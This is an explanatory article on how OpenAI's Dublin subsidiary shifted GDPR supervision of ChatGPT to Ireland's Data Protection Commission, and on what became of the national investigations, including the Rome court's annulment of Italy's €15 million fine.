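# OpenAI's Irish establishment and the supervision of ChatGPT under the GDPR

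## What changed for ChatGPT's regulators on 15 February 2024?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI, a company based in San Francisco. In Europe, its handling of personal data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. National regulators, which the law calls supervisory authorities, enforce the GDPR. They include Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

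Until February 2024, any of these authorities could independently investigate ChatGPT and fine OpenAI. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, took over the service for users in the EEA, and the DPC notified OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary as an establishment under the GDPR. This made the DPC the lead authority for ChatGPT, and the other authorities began cooperating with it instead of acting alone.

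The change affected who may decide whether OpenAI has broken the GDPR. OpenAI's duties towards its users stayed the same. The GDPR already applied to ChatGPT, because Article 3(2) covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people inside it.

### How the GDPR divides the work

By default, under Article 55 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), each supervisory authority exercises its powers in its own country. If this were the only rule, a company with customers all over the EEA would answer to some thirty regulators, who might reach different conclusions about the same software.

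Article 56 overrides the default for "cross-border processing" with a procedure that lawyers call the one-stop-shop. The controller is the company that decides why and how to process personal data. The authority of the country where it has its main or single establishment is the lead authority and the controller's only point of contact for that processing. As an exception, if a case substantially affects people in only one country, that country's authority may handle it, but it must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself.

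Under Article 4(23), processing is "cross-border" only if the company has an establishment in the EU. The company must either have establishments in several member states and process data in the course of their activities, or have a single EU establishment and process data in a way that substantially affects people in more than one member state. A website run from California with users in every European country, but no office in any of them, does not qualify, and Article 55 governs it.

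Where there is a lead authority, Article 60 sets out how it reaches a decision:

1. The lead authority exchanges information with the concerned authorities, meaning chiefly those whose residents the processing substantially affects or who have received a complaint. It then sends them a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them does, the draft binds them all.
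3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit together. Under Article 65 the EDPB has a month, or two in complex cases, to settle the matter by a two-thirds majority. Failing that, a simple majority is enough in the two weeks that follow.
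5. The lead authority must adopt its final decision, on the basis of the EDPB's ruling, within a month of receiving it.

The lead authority therefore runs the case but can be overruled. Under Article 66, a concerned authority that sees an urgent need to act may also impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### Why ChatGPT had no lead authority

When ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, its controller was OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an American company with no establishment in the EEA. It therefore had no lead supervisory authority under Article 56, and each supervisory authority was competent on its own territory.

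The Garante was the first to make use of this. On 30 March 2023, after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT ten days earlier, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban in return for a list of corrective measures. The Rome court (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma) recounted these steps in its 2026 judgment annulling the fine that followed the Garante's investigation. Gizmodo reported that Spain's authority had meanwhile asked the EDPB to look at ChatGPT because of its "large potential impact on the public's privacy rights".

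The EDPB took the matter up at its meeting of 13 April 2023. The main item that day was a dispute over a draft decision on Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The DPC had drafted it as lead authority for Meta, and several other authorities had objected. The EDPB (2023) announced that it had settled by binding decision whether the DPC's final version must include a fine, an additional order to bring the processing into compliance, or both.

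According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), ChatGPT came up under "any other business". OpenAI had no lead authority and there was no draft decision, so the EDPB had no dispute to settle under Article 65. But there was already one national ban, and more investigations could follow in parallel. The members discussed how to keep enforcement consistent and decided to launch a taskforce to exchange information and cooperate on possible action against OpenAI. The secretariat was to gather participants from interested authorities. The taskforce was a voluntary substitute for the one-stop-shop, and each authority kept the power to decide in its own country. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) records that several went on to investigate OpenAI OpCo.

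### The steps to Dublin

By then the Irish company already existed, at least as a legal entity. OpenAI told the Rome court that it had incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The ban therefore cannot have been the original reason for choosing Ireland, though it may have added urgency to what came next.

OpenAI opened the Dublin office in September 2023, on a small scale. Reuters' *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings* (2023) reported nine vacancies, but a version published a day later, *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with numerous job listings* (2023), reported three. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that Dublin would not be the company's European headquarters and that no executive would run the office, at least not yet.

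In its announcement, OpenAI described the Irish office as part of a commitment to "better serve the European market", with planned teams in operations, trust and safety, sales, security engineering and law. It also praised Ireland's technology sector and offered to help with the government's AI strategy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said Ireland "blends a talented workforce with support for innovation and responsible business growth". Kwon told Reuters that Ireland was a good place to engage with Europe on regulation and business development, and that tax had played no part in the choice because OpenAI was not making a profit.

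At the end of 2023, OpenAI emailed its users about a change of provider. Mc Gowran (2024) reported in *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* that the new European privacy policy named the Irish company as controller for people in the EEA and Switzerland, while the San Francisco company remained controller for users in the United Kingdom. The new terms took effect on 15 February 2024, and OpenAI received the DPC's notification the same day.

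Nearly eleven months passed between OpenAI Ireland's incorporation and its recognition. Companies are registered under national company law, whereas "establishment" is a concept of EU data protection law, which Recital 22 of the GDPR ties to the effective and real exercise of activity through stable arrangements. A company that is registered but has no activity does not meet that definition. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* uses the distinction between registration and establishment to explain why the two dates need not coincide.

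It is less obvious why the DPC did not become lead authority in September, when the office opened, since a few employees in rented rooms can be a stable arrangement. The likely reason is that the American company still provided ChatGPT to Europeans until the new terms came into force, and a new office without an executive seems unlikely to have been in charge of their data. In the Rome case, the Garante accepted 15 February 2024 as the date the DPC became lead authority, OpenAI relied on it as the latest possible date, and the court counted from it.

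The change affected who handled a complaint about OpenAI lodged with the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The Data Protection Commission (2025) records that the Dutch authority transferred it to Dublin on 2 April 2024 because the DPC was now competent under Article 56. What happened to cases that national authorities had opened on their own initiative was more contentious, and depended on an earlier EDPB opinion, Opinion 8/2019.

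### What an office must do to count

Under Article 4(16) of the GDPR, the main establishment of a controller with establishments in more than one member state is the place of its central administration in the EU. The exception is when another of its EU establishments decides the purposes and means of processing and has the power to have those decisions implemented. In that case, that establishment is the main one.

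The definition leaves unclear whether a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment if the company takes all its decisions about personal data in California. The French authority put this question to the EDPB in October 2023. On 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's switch, the EDPB answered in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) that such a headquarters does not count. A central administration is a main establishment only if it takes the decisions on purposes and means itself and can have them carried out. If that power lies outside the EU, there is no main establishment for the processing in question, the one-stop-shop does not apply, and every authority remains competent.

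The EDPB relied partly on the GDPR's drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal would have allowed a main establishment even where nobody in the EU took the relevant decisions, but the legislators deleted that passage. The EDPB also argued that one authority deals with a company on behalf of all because it is close to the people who can answer questions about the processing and change it. In its view, an authority close only to a sales office lacks that advantage.

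McDonagh, a partner in an Irish law firm, disputed this reading in *European Data Protection Board Clarifies the One Stop Shop Test*, pointing out that nothing in Article 4(16) expressly requires the central administration to take these decisions. On his reading, the central administration loses its status as main establishment only if another office *in the EU* takes them. He cited a ruling of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that seems to leave room for this. He also objected that the EDPB's stricter test exposes companies to more regulators, which the one-stop-shop was supposed to prevent. The wording favours McDonagh, but the EDPB has the stronger argument on history and purpose. Authorities are likely to follow the EDPB's view until the EU's Court of Justice rules otherwise.

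It is uncertain how far any of this binds OpenAI, because the Rome court classed OpenAI Ireland as a single establishment. (OpenAI's London office, announced in June 2023, does not count because it is outside the EEA.) Article 56 gives the lead to the authority of a main "or single" establishment, but Article 4(16) defines only the main one, and the EDPB expressly left single establishments out of Opinion 04/2024. On a literal reading, a company with one EU office and all its decision-makers in California might get a lead authority, while the same company with two EU offices would not, which is odd. The EDPB's argument about being close to the decision-makers applies just as well to a company with one office, so a court could extend the test to single establishments.

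The EDPB stressed that the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping", so a company cannot simply pick its regulator, and that the burden of proof lies with the controller. The controller can use a privacy policy or its internal records of processing as evidence, but the authorities may demand more and may disagree with its account. They are supposed to share their conclusion with the other concerned authorities early on, and can take the question to the EDPB if they cannot agree. The EDPB wrote these instructions for main establishments, so they are at best a guide for a company with a single office.

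### What commentators made of the move

Most commentators assumed that OpenAI wanted fewer regulators. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) had given this explanation when the office opened, saying that without an EU base OpenAI was exposed to privacy complaints anywhere in the bloc, and that Ireland's regulator was "generally quite friendly to Big Tech". The vacancies, which included a senior lawyer, a privacy programme manager and an Irish policy lead, suggested the same motive. The Business Post's *OpenAI shifts responsibility for data privacy oversight to Dublin* described the new terms as a "quietly announced" move to reduce regulatory risk. This explanation is compatible with OpenAI's own account, given what Kwon had said about regulation, but the emphasis differs.

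Techzine's *OpenAI's new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* derided the office's size. It counted five job openings and described Dublin as merely the headquarters of a legal entity, with a "handful" of employees who could never handle all the European data themselves. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* noted that most user data would still go to San Francisco for processing. That matters less legally than it might seem, because the main-establishment test concerns where people make the decisions, not where the servers are.

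Privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik says in ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* that the American headquarters makes "the actual substantial decisions about the designs". He was hardly a neutral observer, since his complaint had led to the Polish investigation of ChatGPT. But if he was right and the EDPB's test applied to companies with a single EU establishment, OpenAI would have had no claim to a lead authority.

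The other worry was the DPC itself, which had a reputation for being slow and lenient. Article 60 partly addresses leniency by letting other authorities object to a weak draft, as they did in the Facebook dispute of April 2023, which ended with the DPC fining Meta €1.2 billion. Slowness is harder to address because, outside the urgency procedure, the other authorities can object only once the DPC has sent them a draft.

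## Which cases moved to Ireland, and which stayed with national authorities?

The GDPR has no provision for a company that opens its first office in the EEA while a national authority is already investigating it. The French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB to address this gap on 30 April 2019. Ten weeks later, the EDPB replied with *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which covers companies that move their main establishment between EEA countries, close it, or, like OpenAI, set one up where they had none.

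### The rule for pending cases

France and Sweden wanted to know when an authority's competence over a case becomes fixed, so that nothing the company does with its offices afterwards can change it. They suggested four possible moments:

- The authority receives a complaint or, if there is none, starts looking at the processing on its own initiative.
- It opens an investigation and contacts the company.
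- It launches its decision-making procedure.
- It issues the decision that ends the case.

The EDPB chose the final decision, the latest of the four. It reasoned that Article 56 takes priority over Article 55 whenever a situation meets its conditions, even in the middle of a case. The choice was also practical, because it is easy to check whether a final decision exists, which reduces the risk that two authorities claim the lead or that neither does. An authority is also better placed to enforce its decision against a company with an office on its territory.

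The EDPB stated in paragraphs 30 to 32 that once a new establishment is "effective and demonstrated", the authority that began a case can no longer decide it alone. "Every pending proceeding" goes to the lead authority, which continues it under Article 60. If its residents are affected, the original authority remains a concerned authority and may join investigations. The paragraphs contain no exception for nearly finished cases or particular kinds of infringement.

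The EDPB's conclusion describes the lead role switching from one authority to another, which fits OpenAI badly because it had no lead authority before February 2024. But paragraph 31 removes most of the doubt about whether OpenAI's case is covered. There the EDPB added in brackets that it meant proceedings begun without cooperation because the company had no main establishment in the EEA at the time. The ChatGPT investigations of 2023 fit that description.

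When a case moves to a new lead authority, the earlier authority's acts remain valid under paragraph 21, and the new lead can use the evidence the earlier one gathered. The EDPB wrote this about one lead authority replacing another, but the reasoning also holds for an authority that was competent because there was no lead. Italy's ban of March 2023 therefore did not become unlawful retroactively when the DPC took over.

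The drawback of such a late cut-off is that a company can watch an investigation go badly and then open an office in a country it prefers. In paragraph 18, the EDPB listed preventing forum shopping and what it called forum "hopping" among the rule's aims. Its main safeguard, in paragraph 26, is that the company must prove the change is real and made with a lasting purpose, and the authorities should check this effectively so that companies cannot switch regulators by artificial means. On this wording, a real office seems to qualify whatever the company's motive for opening it. If the company later closes the office and has no other in the EEA, the one-stop-shop ends and each authority regains its full powers.

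The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which annulled the Italian fine, classed an EDPB opinion of this kind as soft law, meaning an authoritative guide for courts and regulators but not a primary source of EU law.

### The narrower line in the taskforce's report

In paragraph 16 of the Opinion, the EDPB said that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing and continuous infringements, and it took its definitions of both from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic*. A continuing infringement is an act or omission that lasts over a period. A continuous infringement consists of several acts over a period, each with the elements of the same or a similar offence. For example, a company commits a continuing infringement if its privacy notice lacks required information for a year, and a continuous one if it wrongly refuses a series of access requests.

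An infringement that ended before the Irish establishment existed was no longer continuing in February 2024. For example, if OpenAI had corrected a defective privacy notice in the summer of 2023, there would have been nothing left to stop by the following February, but an authority might still have wanted to fine the company for the months before the correction.

The ChatGPT Taskforce addressed transfers in a footnote to its May 2024 report, three months after the DPC became lead authority. The national investigations were still running, and the taskforce offered only preliminary views on their substance. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) quotes the key words of the footnote, in which the taskforce wrote that pending proceedings "should be transferred" to the lead authority for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

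Under the Opinion, "every pending proceeding" moves, but under the taskforce's footnote, the transfer depends on the kind of infringement. (The taskforce also wrote "should" where the EDPB had written "will", but this matters less.) The quoted words of the footnote do not cover completed infringements, so one could argue that the national authorities keep those cases. The wording does not prove this, because a statement that continuing cases must move does not imply that completed ones stay. It would also be odd for a footnote in a progress report to restrict an opinion that the EDPB had adopted under a formal GDPR procedure.

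The narrower line has some merit. Before February 2024, ChatGPT's processing was not "cross-border" in the GDPR's sense, so each authority was competent when the completed infringements took place. An office opened later arguably shouldn't change who punishes them. But the line splits a single investigation between two authorities, which may then judge the same product on much the same facts. One of the EDPB's aims in 2019 was to limit the risk of competing competences.

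Italy's authority, the Garante, split its case. It announced the €15 million fine in the press release *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024). It also said that it had sent the file to the DPC, which was to continue investigating any infringements that had not ended when OpenAI's European establishment opened. The Garante kept the infringements it regarded as completed, which led to the lawsuit in Rome.

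### The Dutch complaint

The best-documented transfer concerns one person's request for their own data. On 17 June 2023 the complainant asked OpenAI which categories of their personal data it had processed, and requested a copy of everything it had used to train its models, along with the legal ground for using it. The complainant also asked which third parties had supplied or received the data, and whether OpenAI considered any of its processing subject to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The reply was unsatisfactory, and on 4 October 2023 they complained to the Dutch authority.

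OpenAI OpCo was still the controller at that point, and the Dutch authority could have decided the complaint itself. It had not done so by 15 February 2024, and on 2 April it passed the complaint to the Irish authority. The transfer was correct under either version of the rule, because the complaint was still pending and a failure to answer an access request in full continues until the company does so. The case therefore doesn't show whether the Opinion or the footnote is right.

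The Data Protection Commission (DPC) first wrote to OpenAI about the complaint on 25 September 2024, almost six months after receiving it. Irish law requires the DPC to consider first whether the parties are likely to settle. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution of the complaint and its consequent withdrawal* (2025), the DPC thought they were, because in its experience such disputes have an obvious solution if the company is willing to take part.

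OpenAI replied to the complainant on 16 October 2024. It described the categories of data, the recipients and its retention policy, supplied a copy of the personal data it held, and explained that it trains its models on information publicly available on the internet. The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI did not make their data easy to access. They also raised their right to object to the use of their data for training, including data that search engines can find.

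In its second reply, of 4 November, OpenAI explained that its training data are unstructured, are not linked to particular identities, and have no index for looking people up like a search engine's. It can search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage that mentions the person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

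The DPC considered that OpenAI had provided the requested data and that the dispute appeared to be over. It asked the complainant to reply by a set date if they disagreed, and received no reply. Under Irish law it could then treat the complaint as settled and withdrawn. It informed the Dutch authority of this on 1 April 2025 and signed the record on 9 May, nineteen months after the complaint and thirteen after the transfer.

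So the case ended in a settlement, without a ruling. The complainant had asked for a copy of all their data used in training, and OpenAI had said that it could not find all of it. The settlement leaves open whether that answer satisfies the GDPR, which matters to every company that trains language models. The complainant was dissatisfied when they last gave a recorded view, before OpenAI's second reply. Their silence after that reply may mean that they were content or that they had given up.

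### noyb's complaints in Austria and Norway

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer and activist Max Schrems, filed its first ChatGPT complaint with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name the person, but Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could neither stop ChatGPT from generating inaccurate information nor correct it.

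The DPC had already been lead authority for ten weeks, so this was not a pending case in the sense of Opinion 8/2019. If the DPC's status as lead was valid, Article 56 applied from the start. noyb therefore challenged that status by naming OpenAI OpCo, not the Dublin subsidiary, as the controller and asking the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, does not include the reasons for this request. But the choice of respondent suggests the familiar argument that the people who make decisions about ChatGPT's processing are in San Francisco, which would matter under the main-establishment test.

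On 23 May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to settle the matter with OpenAI and announced that, if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where it considered OpenAI to have its main establishment. In June it asked noyb to clarify its request about the one-stop-shop. Later that month OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In July the authority gave noyb two weeks to contest a settlement, and noyb objected on both procedure and substance.

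On 6 September 2024 the Austrian authority concluded that the case did not fall under its sole jurisdiction. noyb's one-line record of this gives no reasoning, so it is unclear whether the authority examined who makes the decisions at OpenAI or only relied on the DPC's recognition of the Dublin office. The EDPB had asked authorities to exercise effective control over such claims, and noyb had raised the point directly, so a reasoned answer would have been valuable.

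The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin on 20 January 2025. noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025, and no outcome is public. Under Article 60(8) of the GDPR, the authority that received a complaint adopts the decision to reject it, so that the complainant can go to court in their own country. Austria may therefore still have a formal role if noyb loses. If the complaint succeeds, the DPC adopts the decision against OpenAI.

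noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, concerned a much worse error. ChatGPT had falsely described a user as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to adjust its model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. Again it named OpenAI OpCo as the controller.

The one-stop-shop also covers Norway, as an EEA country. The Norwegian complaint went to Dublin in little more than three months, while the Austrian authority took more than four months to rule on its own jurisdiction. By 30 June 2025, noyb was receiving updates on the Norwegian complaint from the DPC and listed it as the lead authority. In early 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

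Both complaints concern what ChatGPT was producing after OpenAI Ireland took over the service, or at least errors that OpenAI had allegedly not corrected by then. Even under the taskforce's narrower position, they belonged with the Irish authority. They could have stayed with the Austrian and Norwegian authorities only if noyb's objection to the Irish establishment had succeeded.

### Poland, Spain, France and Germany

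Much less is public about the other investigations that authorities opened in 2023. Poland's began with a complaint by Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who later doubted that anyone in Dublin made the real decisions. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023), dated 29 August, accuses OpenAI OpCo of processing his data unlawfully in ChatGPT. Olejnik asked to see his data and have it corrected, and wanted the authority to make OpenAI produce its privacy risk assessment.

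Olejnik also argued, in the Polish text, that the one-stop-shop did not apply. He relied on the French authority's January 2019 decision to fine Google, a case it had handled itself because it found that Google's Irish office had no power to make decisions about the processing at issue. He hardly needed this argument in August 2023, but after February 2024 it was the only one that could have kept a complaint like his with the Polish authority.

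The Polish authority opened its investigation on 20 September 2023 and, unusually, announced it publicly. According to CPO Magazine's *Another EU Investigation for ChatGPT Following Poland GDPR Complaint*, the authority expected the case to be "difficult", partly because the technology was new and partly because OpenAI had no physical presence in the EU. The EDPB had similarly argued in 2019 that an authority is better able to enforce a decision when the company is on its territory. In November, Olejnik added legal arguments about generative AI in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint* (2023).

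Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists Olejnik's case as "under deliberation" and records no event after the investigation opened. No decision or transfer has been made public. On the rules alone, the case should have gone to Ireland, because Olejnik, like the Dutch complainant, wanted access to his data, and a refusal to grant it would be a continuing infringement.

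Authorities in Spain, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT. The French authority had received at least five complaints. None has announced an outcome. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum reported that only Italy's authority had published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period, which the Forum dated from November 2022 to March 2023. It suggested that the one-stop-shop "may well have absorbed or frozen" several of the investigations, but did not say which.

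The Rome case offers some support for this. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma that various European authorities had sent their investigation files to Ireland once the DPC became lead authority, and it submitted documents as evidence. The judgment does not name these authorities, and the court recorded the claim as OpenAI's argument without making a finding on it. The Dutch authority may be one of them. It is not public whether the Spanish, French or German authorities are too.

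According to a recollection in the Cross-Border Data Forum's article, shortly after the Italian fine, the representative of another EU country's authority announced on a call that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear very soon. If this is accurate, at least one authority besides the Garante still considered itself competent about ten months after the DPC had taken the lead. Fifteen months after Italy announced its fine, no such decision had appeared.

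| Country | Start of the case | Subject | Deciding authority | Public outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2023 | Training data, transparency, age checks and a data breach | Garante for infringements it regarded as completed; DPC for continuing ones | €15 million fine, annulled in March 2026; none from the DPC |
| Spain | Spring 2023 | ChatGPT's compliance with the GDPR | Not public | None |
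| France | Spring 2023 | At least five complaints about ChatGPT | Not public | None |
| Germany (several states) | Spring 2023 | ChatGPT's compliance with the GDPR | Not public | None |
| Poland | Complaint 29 August 2023; investigation 20 September 2023 | Access to data, correction and lawfulness | Not public | None |
| Netherlands | 4 October 2023 | Access to data, including training data | DPC, from 2 April 2024 | Settled, 9 May 2025 |
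| Austria (noyb) | 29 April 2024 | Wrong date of birth and access to data | DPC; Austria would adopt a rejection | None; pending in December 2025 |
| Norway (noyb) | 20 March 2025 | False murder accusation | DPC, by 30 June 2025; Norway would adopt a rejection | None; pending in early 2026 |

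## Why did a Rome court annul Italy's fine?

The Garante lost in court because it decided the case too late. According to the court, the Garante's power to fine OpenAI ended on 15 February 2024, more than eight months before it imposed the fine. The Garante had tried to avoid this problem by keeping only the breaches it considered over by that date. The central question in the lawsuit was therefore whether jurisdiction over completed infringements passes to a company's new lead authority.

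### From a software bug to a €15 million fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also expose subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The bug potentially affected 440 people in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali imposed the fine.

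Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report such a breach to the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI met the deadline but reported the breach only to the DPC, on 23 March. It said it had expected the DPC to inform the other authorities. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary the day after the report, and the Garante imposed its temporary ban a week after the report.

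When the Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, it set nine conditions. The last required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page, all without that agreement. The Garante objected strongly. OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding and offered to run a new campaign.

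The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, mostly about ChatGPT as it was on the day of the ban. Twenty days later, the DPC became the lead authority. The Garante could have anticipated this, since OpenAI's new privacy policy was dated 15 December 2023. But by January it was too late to finish the case before the change, because OpenAI still had to file its defence, which it did in March, and attend a hearing in April.

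In decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

### What the Garante kept and what it sent to Dublin

The decision divided the case as follows:

| Alleged breach | When the Garante considered it complete | Result |
|---|---|---|
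| No documented legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million fine |
| Inadequate privacy information | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| Failure to report the data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the agreed information campaign | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |
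| Inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's output | Still continuing | Sent to the DPC |
| Validity of the legal basis OpenAI chose for training | Still continuing | Sent to the DPC |

The first and last rows show how subtle the division could be. The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to prove that it had picked one before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI later relied on "legitimate interest", a ground that does not require people's consent, and the Garante left the DPC to decide whether relying on it was valid.

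The Garante argued that it had been competent for Italy until 15 February 2024, and that a case moves to a new lead authority only if the breach is still under way. It relied on paragraph 16 of Opinion 8/2019, which refers to continuing and continuous infringements. It also cited EDPB guidelines under which separate breaches can attract separate fines, and inferred that separate authorities could impose them. This inference adds little, because rules for adding up fines do not determine who may impose them. The ChatGPT Taskforce's footnote on transfers would have been more useful, but the Garante cited the taskforce's report only on the accuracy of ChatGPT's output.

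Some of the dates in the table are doubtful. The lack of an age check is an omission that continues until the company adds one, so it is a continuing infringement under the definition the Garante itself quoted. Yet the Garante treated that breach, and two others like it, as complete on launch day. But when it calculated the fine, it described the same three breaches as lasting four months, until its ban ended them.

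The breaches may well have ended before OpenAI's Irish establishment was set up in February 2024, since OpenAI had by then rewritten its privacy notice and introduced age checks. That would be enough for the Garante's case if the only question is whether a breach was still going on at that point. But the Garante also insisted that the breaches were not of a continuing kind, which is much harder to defend.

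### How the court reasoned

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. Filing the lawsuit had already automatically suspended the media campaign. On 18 March 2026 a single judge annulled the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* gives the judgment's number as 4153/2026, and PPC Land reports that the full reasoning came out on 28 May.

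The court began with the transfer rule in Opinion 8/2019, under which every pending proceeding goes to the new lead authority. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024. Once the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, however, the Garante should have transferred the case immediately and cooperated with the DPC. The Garante did not adopt a final decision until November, when it was no longer competent to do so.

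In reply, the Garante relied on paragraph 16, which ties the Opinion "mainly" to continuing and continuous infringements. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It read the EDPB as describing the usual case, since a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one. But a completed infringement can raise the same problem if the authority has not yet reached a final decision.

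The court was right about the word, but its reading of the rest of the sentence is less convincing. The EDPB explained that, for a change of establishment to intervene, infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time". This describes a requirement, and suggests that the EDPB was thinking of infringements still under way when the change occurs. The explanation is a little muddled, though, because the proceeding has to last long enough, not the infringement, and an authority can spend years investigating an infringement that lasted a few hours.

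The court also objected that the Garante's approach meant deciding part of the merits, namely whether each breach was completed or continuing, before settling which authority was competent. Competence has to be settled first. The court added that judges would then have to assess matters on which the competent authority had not yet used its powers, which Italian administrative procedure forbids. Cases would also be split between authorities, as this one had been.

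The Garante's trouble with its own dates supports the court's worry about uncertainty. But competence under the GDPR often depends on the facts of a case. For instance, a national authority can use the exception for local cases only after someone finds out where the affected people live, and determining whether a breach had ended by a given date is not obviously harder.

Both sides invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The Garante took the relevant act to be the breach, while OpenAI took it to be the final decision. The court thought the Garante's reliance on the principle was irrelevant, because the principle concerns changes in the law and the GDPR had applied throughout. The only change was factual. OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU, and the Opinion set out the consequences of that.

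As further confirmation, the court noted that other authorities had given up their cases and sent their files to Dublin. It adopted OpenAI's account of this, citing three documents the company had filed. The court described those cases as concerning the same offences, but did not address the key question of whether the authorities had handed over breaches that had already ended.

Last, the court considered three exceptions that might have allowed the fine: purely local cases, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority chooses not to handle. It found that none applied. It also cited two rulings in which the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court, had based the Garante's powers on the presence of a company or stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither. But by that reasoning the Garante would have had no power over OpenAI in 2023 either, even though the court had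 just accepted that the proceedings began lawfully.

The court annulled decision no. 755, including the media campaign, and ordered each side to bear its own costs because the questions were new. It did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, which disputed the alleged breaches, the date from which the GDPR applied to ChatGPT, and the size of the penalties. The court therefore left all the privacy questions undecided.

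### Did Ireland gain the power that Italy lost?

In June 2026 the European Law Blog published *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment by Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the establishment on its territory. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU during ChatGPT's launch period, so, they say, Ireland had no connection with what the company did then. In their view, the court explained why the Garante had lost its power, but not how the DPC could have acquired it.

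If they are right, no authority can now punish breaches that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. This would apply across the EU, because the other national authorities lost their power on the same day as the Garante.

Christakis and Monga illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU establishment and faces separate investigations by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek gained a recognised EU office a month before one of them fined it, that fine and any others still pending would be invalid under the Rome court's logic. If the new lead authority could not deal with earlier conduct either, DeepSeek would escape punishment for any violations that had already ended.

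The first half of this scenario follows from Opinion 8/2019, if the office is genuine. The second half depends on whether a lead authority can act on conduct that predates the establishment, and the texts support different answers.

Article 4(23) of the GDPR supports Christakis and Monga. Where a company has a single EU establishment, processing is cross-border only if it takes place in the context of that establishment's activities. OpenAI's processing in early 2023 cannot meet this condition, and Article 56 gives a lead authority power only over cross-border processing. The court quoted the definition but did not apply it to the launch period. The Garante could hardly object, because it had written in its own decision that the processing was cross-border because it could affect people in several countries. It did not mention the establishment condition, which was probably its best argument.

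In paragraph 20 of the Opinion, the EDPB likewise gave the example of an establishment "responsible for" the cross-border processing involved in the alleged infringement. OpenAI Ireland was not responsible for ChatGPT in March 2023.

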